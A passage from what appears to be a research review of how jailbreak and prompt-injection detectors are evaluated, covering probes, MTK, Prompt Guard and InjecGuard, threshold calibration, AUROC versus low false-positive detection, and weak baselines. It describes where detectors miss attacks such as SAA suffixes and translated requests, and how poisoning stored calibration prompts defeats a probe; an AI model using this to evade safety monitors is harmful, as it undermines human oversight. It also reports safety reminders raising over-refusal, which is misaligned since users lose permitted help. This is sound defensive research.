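4. Do the same for every other dataset, then calculate the overall result from all the recorded scores.

Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts at random into five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, so the training data includes prompts from nearly every source. The table compares the AUROC from the two methods.

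| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports that the gaps were 8.0 to 16.5 points, where a point is 0.01 of AUROC (the rounded figures for the smallest model imply 16.9). Accuracy losses on individual datasets varied more. With Llama, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Results also varied by model. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool output, out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its injections and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A good cross-validation score is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will do on any particular new source.

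About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset, so a probe could still have trained on some of the prompts it was tested on. Removing the copies would probably widen the gap.

### What the probes relied on

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each ideally representing one concept. With the raw activations, accuracy was 89.1%. The source was therefore easy to identify, but this alone doesn't prove that the attack detectors used that information.

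To look for signs that they did, Fomin checked how much each feature's weight in the detector depended on any single dataset:

retention = the lowest value, across all datasets, of (weight with that dataset left out ÷ weight with all datasets included)

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A value near zero means the feature matters only because of one dataset, and a negative value means its weight changes sign. Fomin labels features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the Llama figure would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

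Low retention doesn't always mean a feature is spurious. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama depended on Mosscap, which supplied nearly all the password-extraction attempts. A feature that correctly recognized such attempts would also lose its weight without Mosscap. Removing all 14 features lowered the average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

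Standard remedies didn't close it either. Fomin tried seven:

- training the probe against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset
- giving small datasets more weight, in two different ways
- balancing the categories of attack
- balancing attacks and harmless prompts
- removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset
- setting the shortcut features to zero

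Zeroing the shortcuts on Gemma gave the best result, a gain of 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions did worst, losing 1.75 points overall, with a gain of 21.4 points on one set of email injections and a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some directions that identify a dataset apparently also help to identify attacks, which isn't surprising if a dataset contains only one kind of attack.

In a later paper, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, then read the model's activations. This raised AUROC on held-out datasets by up to about 4 points, though they don't claim it closes the gap. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

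An experiment that edited the prompts provides more direct evidence of shortcuts. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Every probe scored above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets, but one that scored 99.4% caught none of the requests in HarmBench. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original datasets.

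They then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests to remove their typical phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The probes had therefore relied heavily on these datasets' typical phrasing. They were also trained on only one dataset of each kind, which gave them more opportunity to learn shortcuts than Fomin's probes had.

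### Other explanations for the gap

Some of the fall in Fomin's scores may come from differences in what datasets count as an attack, rather than from shortcuts. BIPIA, the largest of the 17 datasets, contains instructions hidden in documents such as emails. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) left out several of its categories because the hidden instructions were harmless tasks, such as recommending a book, which a detector is arguably right to let through. Fomin's Llama probe was only 63.1% accurate on BIPIA, and some of its errors may be disagreements about labels.

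Fomin's method of calculating the overall AUROC may also exaggerate the fall. Leaving out each dataset in turn produces 17 probes, and Fomin ranks all their scores together. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the combined ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. But this can't explain the whole fall, because the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 on the six mixed datasets, where the ranking can be checked separately.

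In other cases, leaving out one dataset is too easy a test because a similar one remains in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and a probe tested on one had trained on the other. When Fomin left out both, average accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Researchers who use this test therefore need to check whether any remaining dataset closely resembles the one they left out.

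Fomin also says that the test doesn't measure resistance to an adversary. Each held-out dataset is a static attack set, so a detector could do well on all 17 and still fail against the search attack that Nasr and colleagues used on filters. But a simple probe takes only minutes to train, so a team can run this test before an adaptive one. If the detector fails on attacks that nobody designed to evade it, the team has found a problem without needing the adaptive test.

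### The comparison with released detectors

Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, so the comparison with other companies' detectors deserves a close look. It covers Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaGuard, and an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model that Fomin asked to judge whether each prompt was safe. The table shows the percentage of attacks each one caught, and the percentage Fomin's probe caught with its threshold set to give the same false positive rate.

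| Kind of attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, 0.4% FPR | LlamaGuard | Probe, 3.0% FPR | Llama as judge | Probe, 4.4% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 63.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Injections in documents and emails | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 60.4 | 7.1 | 64.9 |
| Injections in tool output | n/a | 24.3 | n/a | 87.9 | 21.5 | 94.5 |
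| Password extraction | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 54.1 | 31.8 | 63.4 |

In the introduction to *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin writes that at matched false-positive rates, probes beat LlamaGuard, the judge and Prompt Guard 2 on injections both in documents and emails and in tool output. The table supports this for LlamaGuard and the judge, but Prompt Guard 2 caught almost twice as many document and email injections as the probe. Prompt Guard 2 also did much better on jailbreaks and password extraction. It can't process tool descriptions, so there is no comparison for injections in tool output. The probe caught more document and email injections (66.7%) at its default threshold, but it then wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts instead of 0.4%.

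The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. In a separate test on injections, four versions of the instructions caught between 11% and 93%, and the version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. The best practical version caught 46.0% with an FPR of 3.5%, well below the probe's 68.2% at about the same FPR. The probe's advantage is therefore real but smaller than the 7.1% in the table suggests. To Fomin's credit, the appendix includes all the figures needed for these corrections.

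### Harmless prompts that contain suspicious words

A detector that relies on typical attack wording will also flag harmless prompts that use it. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) measures this with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words such as "ignore". Li and Liu looked for words that were much more common in injections than in ordinary prompts, and had a language model and three people with security expertise narrow down the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote sentences containing one, two or three of these words. The table also gives the share of attacks that each detector caught in other datasets.

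| Detector | NotInject prompts wrongly flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard caught nearly all the attacks but let through only three of the 339 harmless prompts in NotInject. Llama Guard 3 raised only one false alarm on NotInject but missed most of the attacks. Because NotInject contains no attacks, a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score on it, so the results on harmless prompts and on attacks are only meaningful together.

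Li and Liu ran an early version of their own detector, InjecGuard, on each token in its vocabulary separately to find the ones it treated as attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens and retrained the detector with these prompts included. This cut its false alarm rate on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7% and slightly increased the share of attacks it caught. They didn't train on NotInject, but GPT-4o-mini had also written the NotInject prompts, in much the same way as the new training prompts. The improvement might therefore be smaller on harmless prompts from real users.

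In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested similar training on both sorts of prompt. Their best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on its ordinary test set, where it wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. It flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections, mostly real conversations with chatbots, that mentioned topics such as security or system prompts. It also flagged 48.1% of 600 harmless prompts that the team had written to resemble attacks. Labelling errors can't explain these rates, since two people checked a sample of 200 prompts and disagreed about whether a prompt was harmless in only one case.

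Adding 419 prompts like the team's own to the training data cut false alarms on the team's prompts from 48.1% to 0.1%, but those on the public prompts only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%. A smaller detector showed a similar pattern, with false alarms falling from 48.4% to 1.2% on the team's prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones. Testing only on the team's prompts would have made this remedy look almost perfect. Shire and Kim didn't try training on harmless prompts from public collections, which might work better.

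Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either. None of the three trained detectors could keep its F1 score above 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. The best detector gave about a third of the difficult harmless prompts a score above 0.9, so these weren't borderline cases.

Phrasing explains part of the result. The best detector flagged 59.1% of public prompts that contained explicit commands, such as telling the model to play a character, and 24.7% of the rest. The prompts' source had a smaller, separate effect, possibly because the detectors learned to associate GPT-4o-mini's style with harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten every harmless prompt in the training data, but it had also written about half of the attacks, which would have weakened that association.

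These rates don't predict how often a detector would wrongly flag ordinary users' prompts, because Shire and Kim chose the prompts for their difficult subject matter. They matter most to companies whose users often discuss computer security. The rates also vary widely between detectors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the safety classifier Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of NotInject prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three, far fewer than PromptGuard did.

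Relying on wording also causes missed attacks. Biswas took three released detectors, set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, and kept that threshold for other datasets. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of 1% or less, so sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer wouldn't catch these errors. All three had trouble with injections that changed the model's behavior without using harmful language, for example by making it answer in another language.

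### Jailbreaks that appear after training

Even a detector that works on many sources will meet new attacks once it is in use. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, an increase that a random split of the data would have hidden.

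Retraining the detector every week fixed most of the problem, even without new human labels. Each week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the team used those labels to train the next one. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same as retraining with correct labels, compared with 95.8% without retraining. It worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. It helped much less when the team started with human labels for only the first week.

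Here too, the high detection rates may partly reflect differences between the prompts' sources. Nearly all the jailbreaks came from websites where people share them, while the harmless prompts came from real chatbot conversations. The team also made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by reusing 76 templates with different harmful requests. This probably made the task easier throughout, but it doesn't explain why the fixed detector got worse.

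The detector did much worse on types of attack that were absent from its training data, catching 14% of successful GCG prompts and 10% of successful AutoDAN prompts. Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that tests a suspicious prompt's effect rather than its wording. If a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the request inside the prompt with ten other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers those too. The monitor caught 79% of successful GCG prompts and 51% of successful AutoDAN prompts, but it missed more ordinary jailbreaks than the retrained detector did. The team assumed throughout that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

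## MTK and other internal detectors at realistic false-alarm rates

Most of the detectors in the previous section were trained on labelled attacks, so they could learn quirks of the attack datasets. MTK, a detector that reads a model's internal activations, needs no examples of jailbreaks. It was published in June 2026 with a reported average AUROC of 0.94. In November, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) found that MTK misses most attacks when its threshold is set so that it flags almost no ordinary users.

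### How MTK works

MTK compares each new prompt with a reference bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The malicious ones are plain harmful requests without any disguise. At each layer of the model, MTK takes the activations at the prompt's last token and sorts all 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are. It then records the average rank of the ten nearest benign prompts, which works out as

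rank at a layer = 5.5 + average number of malicious prompts ahead of each of those ten

If the ten closest reference prompts are all benign, the result is 5.5. If 20 malicious prompts come first and ten benign ones follow, it is 25.5.

The ranks from all the layers form a sequence. According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, a harmless prompt stays close to other harmless prompts throughout, while a jailbreak is close to malicious prompts at some layers and moves closer to harmless ones later. MTK trains an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data points, on the sequences of harmless prompts. It then flags any new prompt whose anomaly score is above a threshold.

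### What its authors reported

The MTK team tested ten attacks on four open models, and MTK had a higher AUROC than seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. On Llama-2-7B, it caught 95% of GCG prompts while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The 2% figure is a little optimistic because a quarter of the benign reference prompts came from the same collection as those test prompts, and the team kept only prompts that the model didn't refuse.

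The MTK paper also reports an adaptive test, which added a term to GCG's objective to make a prompt's activations resemble those of the benign reference prompts. MTK's ranks have no gradient, so the attack used distances between activations instead. In the version that the paper presents as strongest, the attack jailbroke Llama-2 72% of the time and MTK caught 76% of the prompts. The paper multiplied the attack success rate by the share that MTK missed to estimate the chance that an attack both worked and escaped detection, which was 17% for Llama-2 and 13% for Vicuna-7B. Similar attacks on four earlier detectors averaged 60% on Llama-2 and 88% on Vicuna, so MTK did much better.

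The multiplication assumes that MTK catches working jailbreaks as often as failed ones, which may not be true. The team also reports an average detection rate of 85% over 27 configurations of the attack on Llama-2. In six, the attack never jailbroke the model and MTK caught every prompt. Excluding them lowers the average to 81%. A bigger gap is that every adaptive attack was a version of GCG. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues used needs no gradients and would be well suited to testing a detector like this one.

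### Setting the threshold

A detector's anomaly score only becomes a decision once someone picks a threshold. The usual method needs no attacks. To allow an FPR of 5%, a team scores a set of harmless prompts, called the calibration set, and chooses

threshold = the score that 5% of the calibration prompts exceed

A threshold set at a 5% FPR on 200 calibration prompts will flag ten of them. The FPR will stay near 5% on new prompts that resemble the calibration set, but may differ on other prompts.

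Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with MTK's released code. They calibrated it on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions that the MTK team had also used for calibration, and then ran it on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users. The false-alarm rate, nominally 5%, was 23.6% for Llama-2, 11.6% for Llama-3, 27.2% for Mistral and 25.2% for Vicuna. They estimate that chance variation from calibrating on only 200 prompts could explain a rate of about 9% at most.

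This is partly because MTK's reference bank also contains Dolly prompts, so other Dolly prompts get unusually low anomaly scores. But detectors without Dolly in their reference data had the problem too. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, thresholds set on Dolly produced false-alarm rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also caught far fewer attacks. On Llama-2, average detection over twelve families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and detection of GCG fell from 92.9% to 42.9%, though there were only 42 GCG prompts for that model. The high detection rate therefore depended on a threshold that would have flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. (The MTK team used ToxicChat in its main tests as well, but the released code leaves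 out the thresholding step, so nobody can check exactly how those thresholds compare.)

A threshold can also stop giving the intended false-positive rate (FPR) when the underlying model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold at 1% FPR, and then replaced the model with a newer version. The FPR at least doubled in ten of 18 such tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, because an update that raises every score by the same amount pushes harmless prompts over the threshold without changing the ranking.

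Eight of the ten increases came from tests that mostly replaced a raw base model with its chat version, so routine updates may cause less trouble. Recalculating the threshold on stored harmless prompts also restored the FPR without new labels. The stored prompts then need protecting, because when Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold rose so far that the probes flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

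### High AUROC, few attacks caught

Tehabsim and colleagues compared MTK with three other internal detectors and a perplexity filter. One of the three was a plain linear probe, which they trained on the same 1,600 reference prompts. The table shows the average over the twelve attack families, with thresholds set on ToxicChat.

| Model | AUROC, MTK | AUROC, probe | Caught at 5% FPR, MTK | Caught at 5% FPR, probe | Caught at 1% FPR, MTK | Caught at 1% FPR, probe |
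|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.935 | 0.950 | 57.0% | 70.5% | 12.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.962 | 0.938 | 74.2% | 68.3% | 17.4% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.943 | 0.881 | 60.8% | 50.6% | 16.0% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.912 | 0.889 | 55.4% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 18.8% |

On Llama-3 and Mistral, MTK has the higher AUROC, but the probe catches roughly twice as many attacks at 1% FPR. Someone choosing by AUROC would pick the wrong detector for a service that can tolerate few false alarms. On Vicuna, MTK catches more attacks at a nominal 1% FPR, although its measured FPR was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the probe. These rates are rough, since 1% of the 500 test prompts is only five. Still, MTK's added complexity shows no clear advantage over the probe at 1%, and the original evaluation of MTK did not compare it with a probe.

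On Llama-2, the perplexity filter's average AUROC was 0.574, barely better than chance, yet it caught 17.1% of attacks at 1% FPR, more than MTK did. The filter is extremely good at spotting gibberish but useless against fluent prompts, and AUROC averages its performance on the two.

The largest discrepancies involved SAA, an attack that combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search.

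| Detector and model | AUROC on SAA | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Mistral | 0.981 | 0.2% | 100% |
| MTK, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GradSafe, Llama-2 | 0.957 | 0.0% | 81.2% |
| Linear probe, Mistral | 0.968 | 0.0% | 46.6% |
| HiddenDetect, Llama-3 | 0.090 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An AUROC of 0.942 means that a randomly chosen attack has a 94.2% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Suppose every SAA prompt got the same score, higher than exactly 94.2% of harmless prompts. The AUROC would be 0.942, but a threshold that allows 5% false positives would be higher than 95% of harmless prompts and so would miss every attack, while one that allows 6% would catch them all. MTK's results on Llama-2 look much like this, with its detection of SAA rising from 11.4% to 100% as the measured FPR went from 5.4%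 to 7.6%.

AUROC hides such failures because it gives equal weight to every FPR from 0% to 100%. A detector that caught nothing at FPRs up to 1% and everything above that would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

The SAA prompts that the MTK team released all contain the same underlying request, which might have made them a special case. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 more with different requests. At 5% FPR, MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When the suffix was removed, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. MTK also missed attacks from other families. On Llama-2, it caught 3.4% of requests translated into Zulu at 5% FPR, with an AUROC of 0.902.

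### Where AUROC is still useful

AUROC helps to explain why a detector misses an attack. HiddenDetect on SAA and MTK on Llama-2 both have a detection rate of zero at 1% FPR, but their AUROCs show different problems. HiddenDetect's AUROC of 0.090 means it usually scores SAA attacks below harmless prompts, so no sensible threshold would help and it needs a different signal. MTK's AUROC of 0.942 means it mostly ranks attacks above harmless prompts, and the problem lies near the threshold.

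AUROC is also easier to measure. It uses every prompt in the test set, whereas an estimate at 0.1% FPR from 500 harmless prompts would depend on whether a single prompt crossed the threshold. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of attacks in the test set, it is fairer than precision for comparing results from test sets with different mixtures. A paper can report AUROC as long as it also gives the detection rate at a low, fixed FPR for each kind of attack. The MTK paper did this for GCG, where its detector caught 93% of attacks at 5% FPR, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

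### What happens when the reference bank changes

Even a detector that needs no jailbreak examples depends on which reference examples it uses. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts and the isolation forest's settings fixed and drew new reference banks at random from the same sources. On Mistral, MTK's detection rate for SAA at 5% FPR ranged from 0% to 100%, depending only on the draw.

The released code fixes the draw with a random seed, a number that determines which prompts the program picks. When the team compared the released seeds with about 50 others, the released seeds gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on Llama-2. The team doesn't suggest a reason. Seeds picked without looking at results would very rarely all rank so high, though the gain was small because average AUROC varied little between seeds.

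They then replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with ones built like SAA attacks and reset the threshold to 5% FPR each time. The table gives averages over three banks.

| Model | SAA caught, original bank | SAA caught, new bank | Other attacks caught, original bank | Other attacks caught, new bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
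| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

Giving MTK 200 examples of a known attack, SAA, closed the gap on three models but somewhat reduced its detection of other attacks. On Mistral, it made all the results worse. Using 200 ordinary malicious prompts instead had little effect on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the improvement on those two models came from the SAA examples. A company could patch MTK this way after each new attack, but it would have to retest MTK against every other kind of attack each time, and MTK would lose its main advantage, which is that it doesn't need jailbreak examples.

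Some of MTK's apparent ability to recognize SAA came from a spurious correlation with formatting errors. Three malformed entries in one of the source datasets often ranked close to SAA prompts on Llama-2, and banks with more of these entries had a higher AUROC on SAA.

### How far the re-evaluation reaches

The four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current commercial models. The study partly used adapted versions of two detectors, GradSafe and HiddenDetect, so it is a poor basis for ranking them. Some attack families had as few as 19 prompts.

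Nobody optimized the attacks against the detectors, so an attacker who adapted to MTK would probably evade it more often. The 850 new SAA prompts reuse old suffixes with new requests, so some of the prompts that MTK missed may not have jailbroken the model at all. Tehabsim and colleagues count the attack prompts that a detector flags, not the harmful answers it prevents. When they read 40 answers that an automatic judge had labeled harmful, only three contained harm that someone could act on. The low detection rates are therefore good evidence that MTK misses known attacks, but weaker evidence about how much damage would follow.

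### How many alarms would be real

Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high for a chatbot. Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 1999, when Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which one in a thousand is an attack. (The real share is unknown and surely differs between services.) With the threshold from Dolly, MTK on Llama-2 would catch 96.5% of the 1,000 attacks and flag 23.6% of the 999,000 harmless prompts:

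true alarms = 0.965 × 1,000 = 965

false alarms = 0.236 × 999,000 ≈ 235,800

precision = 965 ÷ (965 + 235,800) ≈ 0.4%

If the FPR were exactly 1%, the 12.5% detection rate from the re-evaluation would give 125 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, a precision of 1.2%. The measured FPR at that setting was 1.4%, which gives about 14,000 false alarms and a precision of 0.9%. The stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms but misses 875 attacks instead of 35, so precision hardly improves.

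The MTK paper reports 99% precision for GCG at 1% FPR, which is that high because half of the test prompts were attacks. With the same FPR and 74% detection rate but one attack per thousand prompts, precision would be about 7%. The paper recommends that people review flagged prompts instead of letting the system block them silently. At half a minute per prompt, the 235,800 false alarms in the example would take nearly 2,000 hours to review, about a year's work for one person.

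Other detectors also lose precision when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, a trained prompt-injection detector had a precision of 89.3% with one attack per ten prompts and 7.0% with one per thousand. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied programs that check the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an injection has taken over. A detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. Changing only the mixture of easy and difficult harmless sessions moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

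Some papers do test at lower false-positive rates. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested their prompt-injection detector at 0.1% FPR, where it caught 65.3% of attacks and the best earlier detector caught 9.4%. In the million-prompt example, that would mean 653 true alarms and 999 false ones, a precision of about 40%. This assumes the FPR would stay at 0.1% on a real service's traffic, and MTK's results on Dolly and ToxicChat give some reason to doubt that.

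### If a flag only triggers a second check

False alarms matter much less if they don't block anyone. A detector that needs little compute can screen all prompts and pass the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier, which makes the final decision. A false alarm from the detector then adds only a little computing time and delay.

Suppose MTK keeps its Dolly threshold and the second classifier catches 90% of the attacks it receives, with an FPR of 1%. If the two make their errors independently, their rates multiply. The system then blocks about 870 of the 1,000 attacks and about 2,360 harmless prompts (0.24% of them), for a precision of 27%. A detector could therefore be a reasonable first stage even if it would be unusable alone.

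This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the two stages make errors independently. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, notes that two stages built from the same family of model tend to fail on the same inputs. In the extreme case, the second stage confirms every false alarm from the first and does nothing to reduce the FPR. A team therefore has to measure the combined FPR on real prompts, because multiplying the two published rates may give far too low a figure.

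The second stage also costs money to run. MTK with its Dolly threshold would send nearly a quarter of all traffic to that stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic tested on real traffic, in which the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second.

Another option is to send only the uncertain cases to a second classifier. The system in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) ranks prompts by probe score, sends those nearest the middle of the ranking to a classifier that uses more compute, and averages the two scores. AUROC is more informative about a probe used this way, because the order of prompts well below any blocking threshold affects which ones go to the second classifier.

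## Defenses compared with weak or missing baselines

The original evaluation of MTK left out a plain linear probe, which later caught more attacks than MTK at a 1% false-positive rate on three of four models. Arp and colleagues call this kind of omission an inappropriate baseline. A useful defense has to improve on both the undefended model and the simplest defense that might work. A paper that claims more than this must also compare its method with the best existing defense at the same false-positive rate and cost. In each comparison, attackers should try equally hard against both systems. Leaving out any of these comparisons can make a new method look better than it is.

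### The undefended model

Models refuse many jailbreaks even without a defense, so a low attack success rate (ASR) may have little to do with the defense. In their survey of jailbreak filters, Wang, Ji and colleagues put Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, in front of Llama-3-8B and sent it 315 harmful requests in Bengali. Prompt Guard blocked none of the requests, and the ASR was 4.4% both with and without it.

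The average ASR over nine attacks on the same model was 23.7% with no defense and 23.9% with a perplexity filter. A paper that gave only the second number could say that more than three quarters of attacks failed with the filter in place. With SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over the answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt, the average rose to 30.3%. That increase came entirely from one multi-turn attack, so it doesn't show that SmoothLLM is harmful in general.

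Block rates should be compared with how often the undefended model refuses the same prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a probe that reads Llama-2-7B's activations on 800 attack prompts. The probe blocked 514 of them but barely changed the number of successful attacks, because the model would have refused nearly all of the blocked prompts anyway.

### The simplest defense that might work

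A reminder in the system prompt, which takes minutes to write, was the best of the four defenses in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. The paper attacked seven models but tried the defenses on only two. The full results below show the attack success rate (ASR) on 20 attack prompts per model.

| Defense | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
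| Self-reminder | 10% | 5% |
| Keyword blacklist | 35% | 25% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 60% | 5% |
| "Perplexity" filter | 50% | 45% |

These provisional results come from a rule-based judge that counts an answer as a success if it has at least 50 characters and contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Each prompt accounts for five percentage points, so on Mistral, paraphrasing did worse than no defense by only two prompts.

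The "perplexity" filter scores a prompt by features such as its density of special characters and doesn't compute perplexity, so its failure is weak evidence about real perplexity filters. This is a common risk with baselines, because a team that writes its own quick version of a rival method may beat something quite different from what readers have in mind.

Xu and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing 13 attacks against five defenses and comparing four automated judges. They used Security Cube, an evaluation framework they built partly because most earlier studies had measured attacks by ASR alone. The table gives the share of the original ASR that each defense removed, averaged over the 13 attacks, and the delay each defense added.

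| Defense | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 91% | 31% | 1.4 s |
| Hidden State Guard (reads activations) | 92% | 88% | 3.2 s |
| Circuit Breakers | 77% | 71% | 0.2 s |
| Llama Guard | 58% | 69% | 0.8 s |
| Aligner (rewrites answers) | 39% | 45% | 29.7 s |

On Llama-3, the reminder nearly matched the best defense, while on Mistral it came last. A team whose new defense removed 75% of the ASR could therefore report a large win over the reminder on Mistral but would lose to it on Llama-3. Xu and colleagues suggest that a reminder depends on how much safety training the model already has. (The averages are rough, since they give as much weight to attacks that rarely worked on the undefended model as to those that usually did.)

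Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found that the handwritten reminder had a much smaller effect. It cut the attack success rate on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 by an average of 18%, while RPO and DPP, which use a search program to find protective wording, each cut it by only about 2%.

Reminders can increase over-refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a similar safety prompt on Vicuna-7B with harmless prompts written to mirror harmful ones, and refusals rose from 8% to 39%. On OR-Bench, they rose from 16% to 86%. The seven-model study didn't measure over-refusal for its reminder, and Security Cube checked for lost capability with ordinary tasks such as arithmetic and logic, where a reminder is unlikely to cause problems. A paper should therefore report over-refusal for both the baselines and its own defense.

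### The best existing defense at the same false-positive rate

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which GPT-4.1-mini compares each prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 papers on attacks. It then compares the model's answer with about 900 stored answers to earlier jailbreaks. The table shows the share of attacks on ChatGLM3-6B that each defense flagged and the share of 1,000 harmless prompts it wrongly flagged.

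| Defense | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 93.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 72.0% | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard | 53.5% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.6% | 2.2% |

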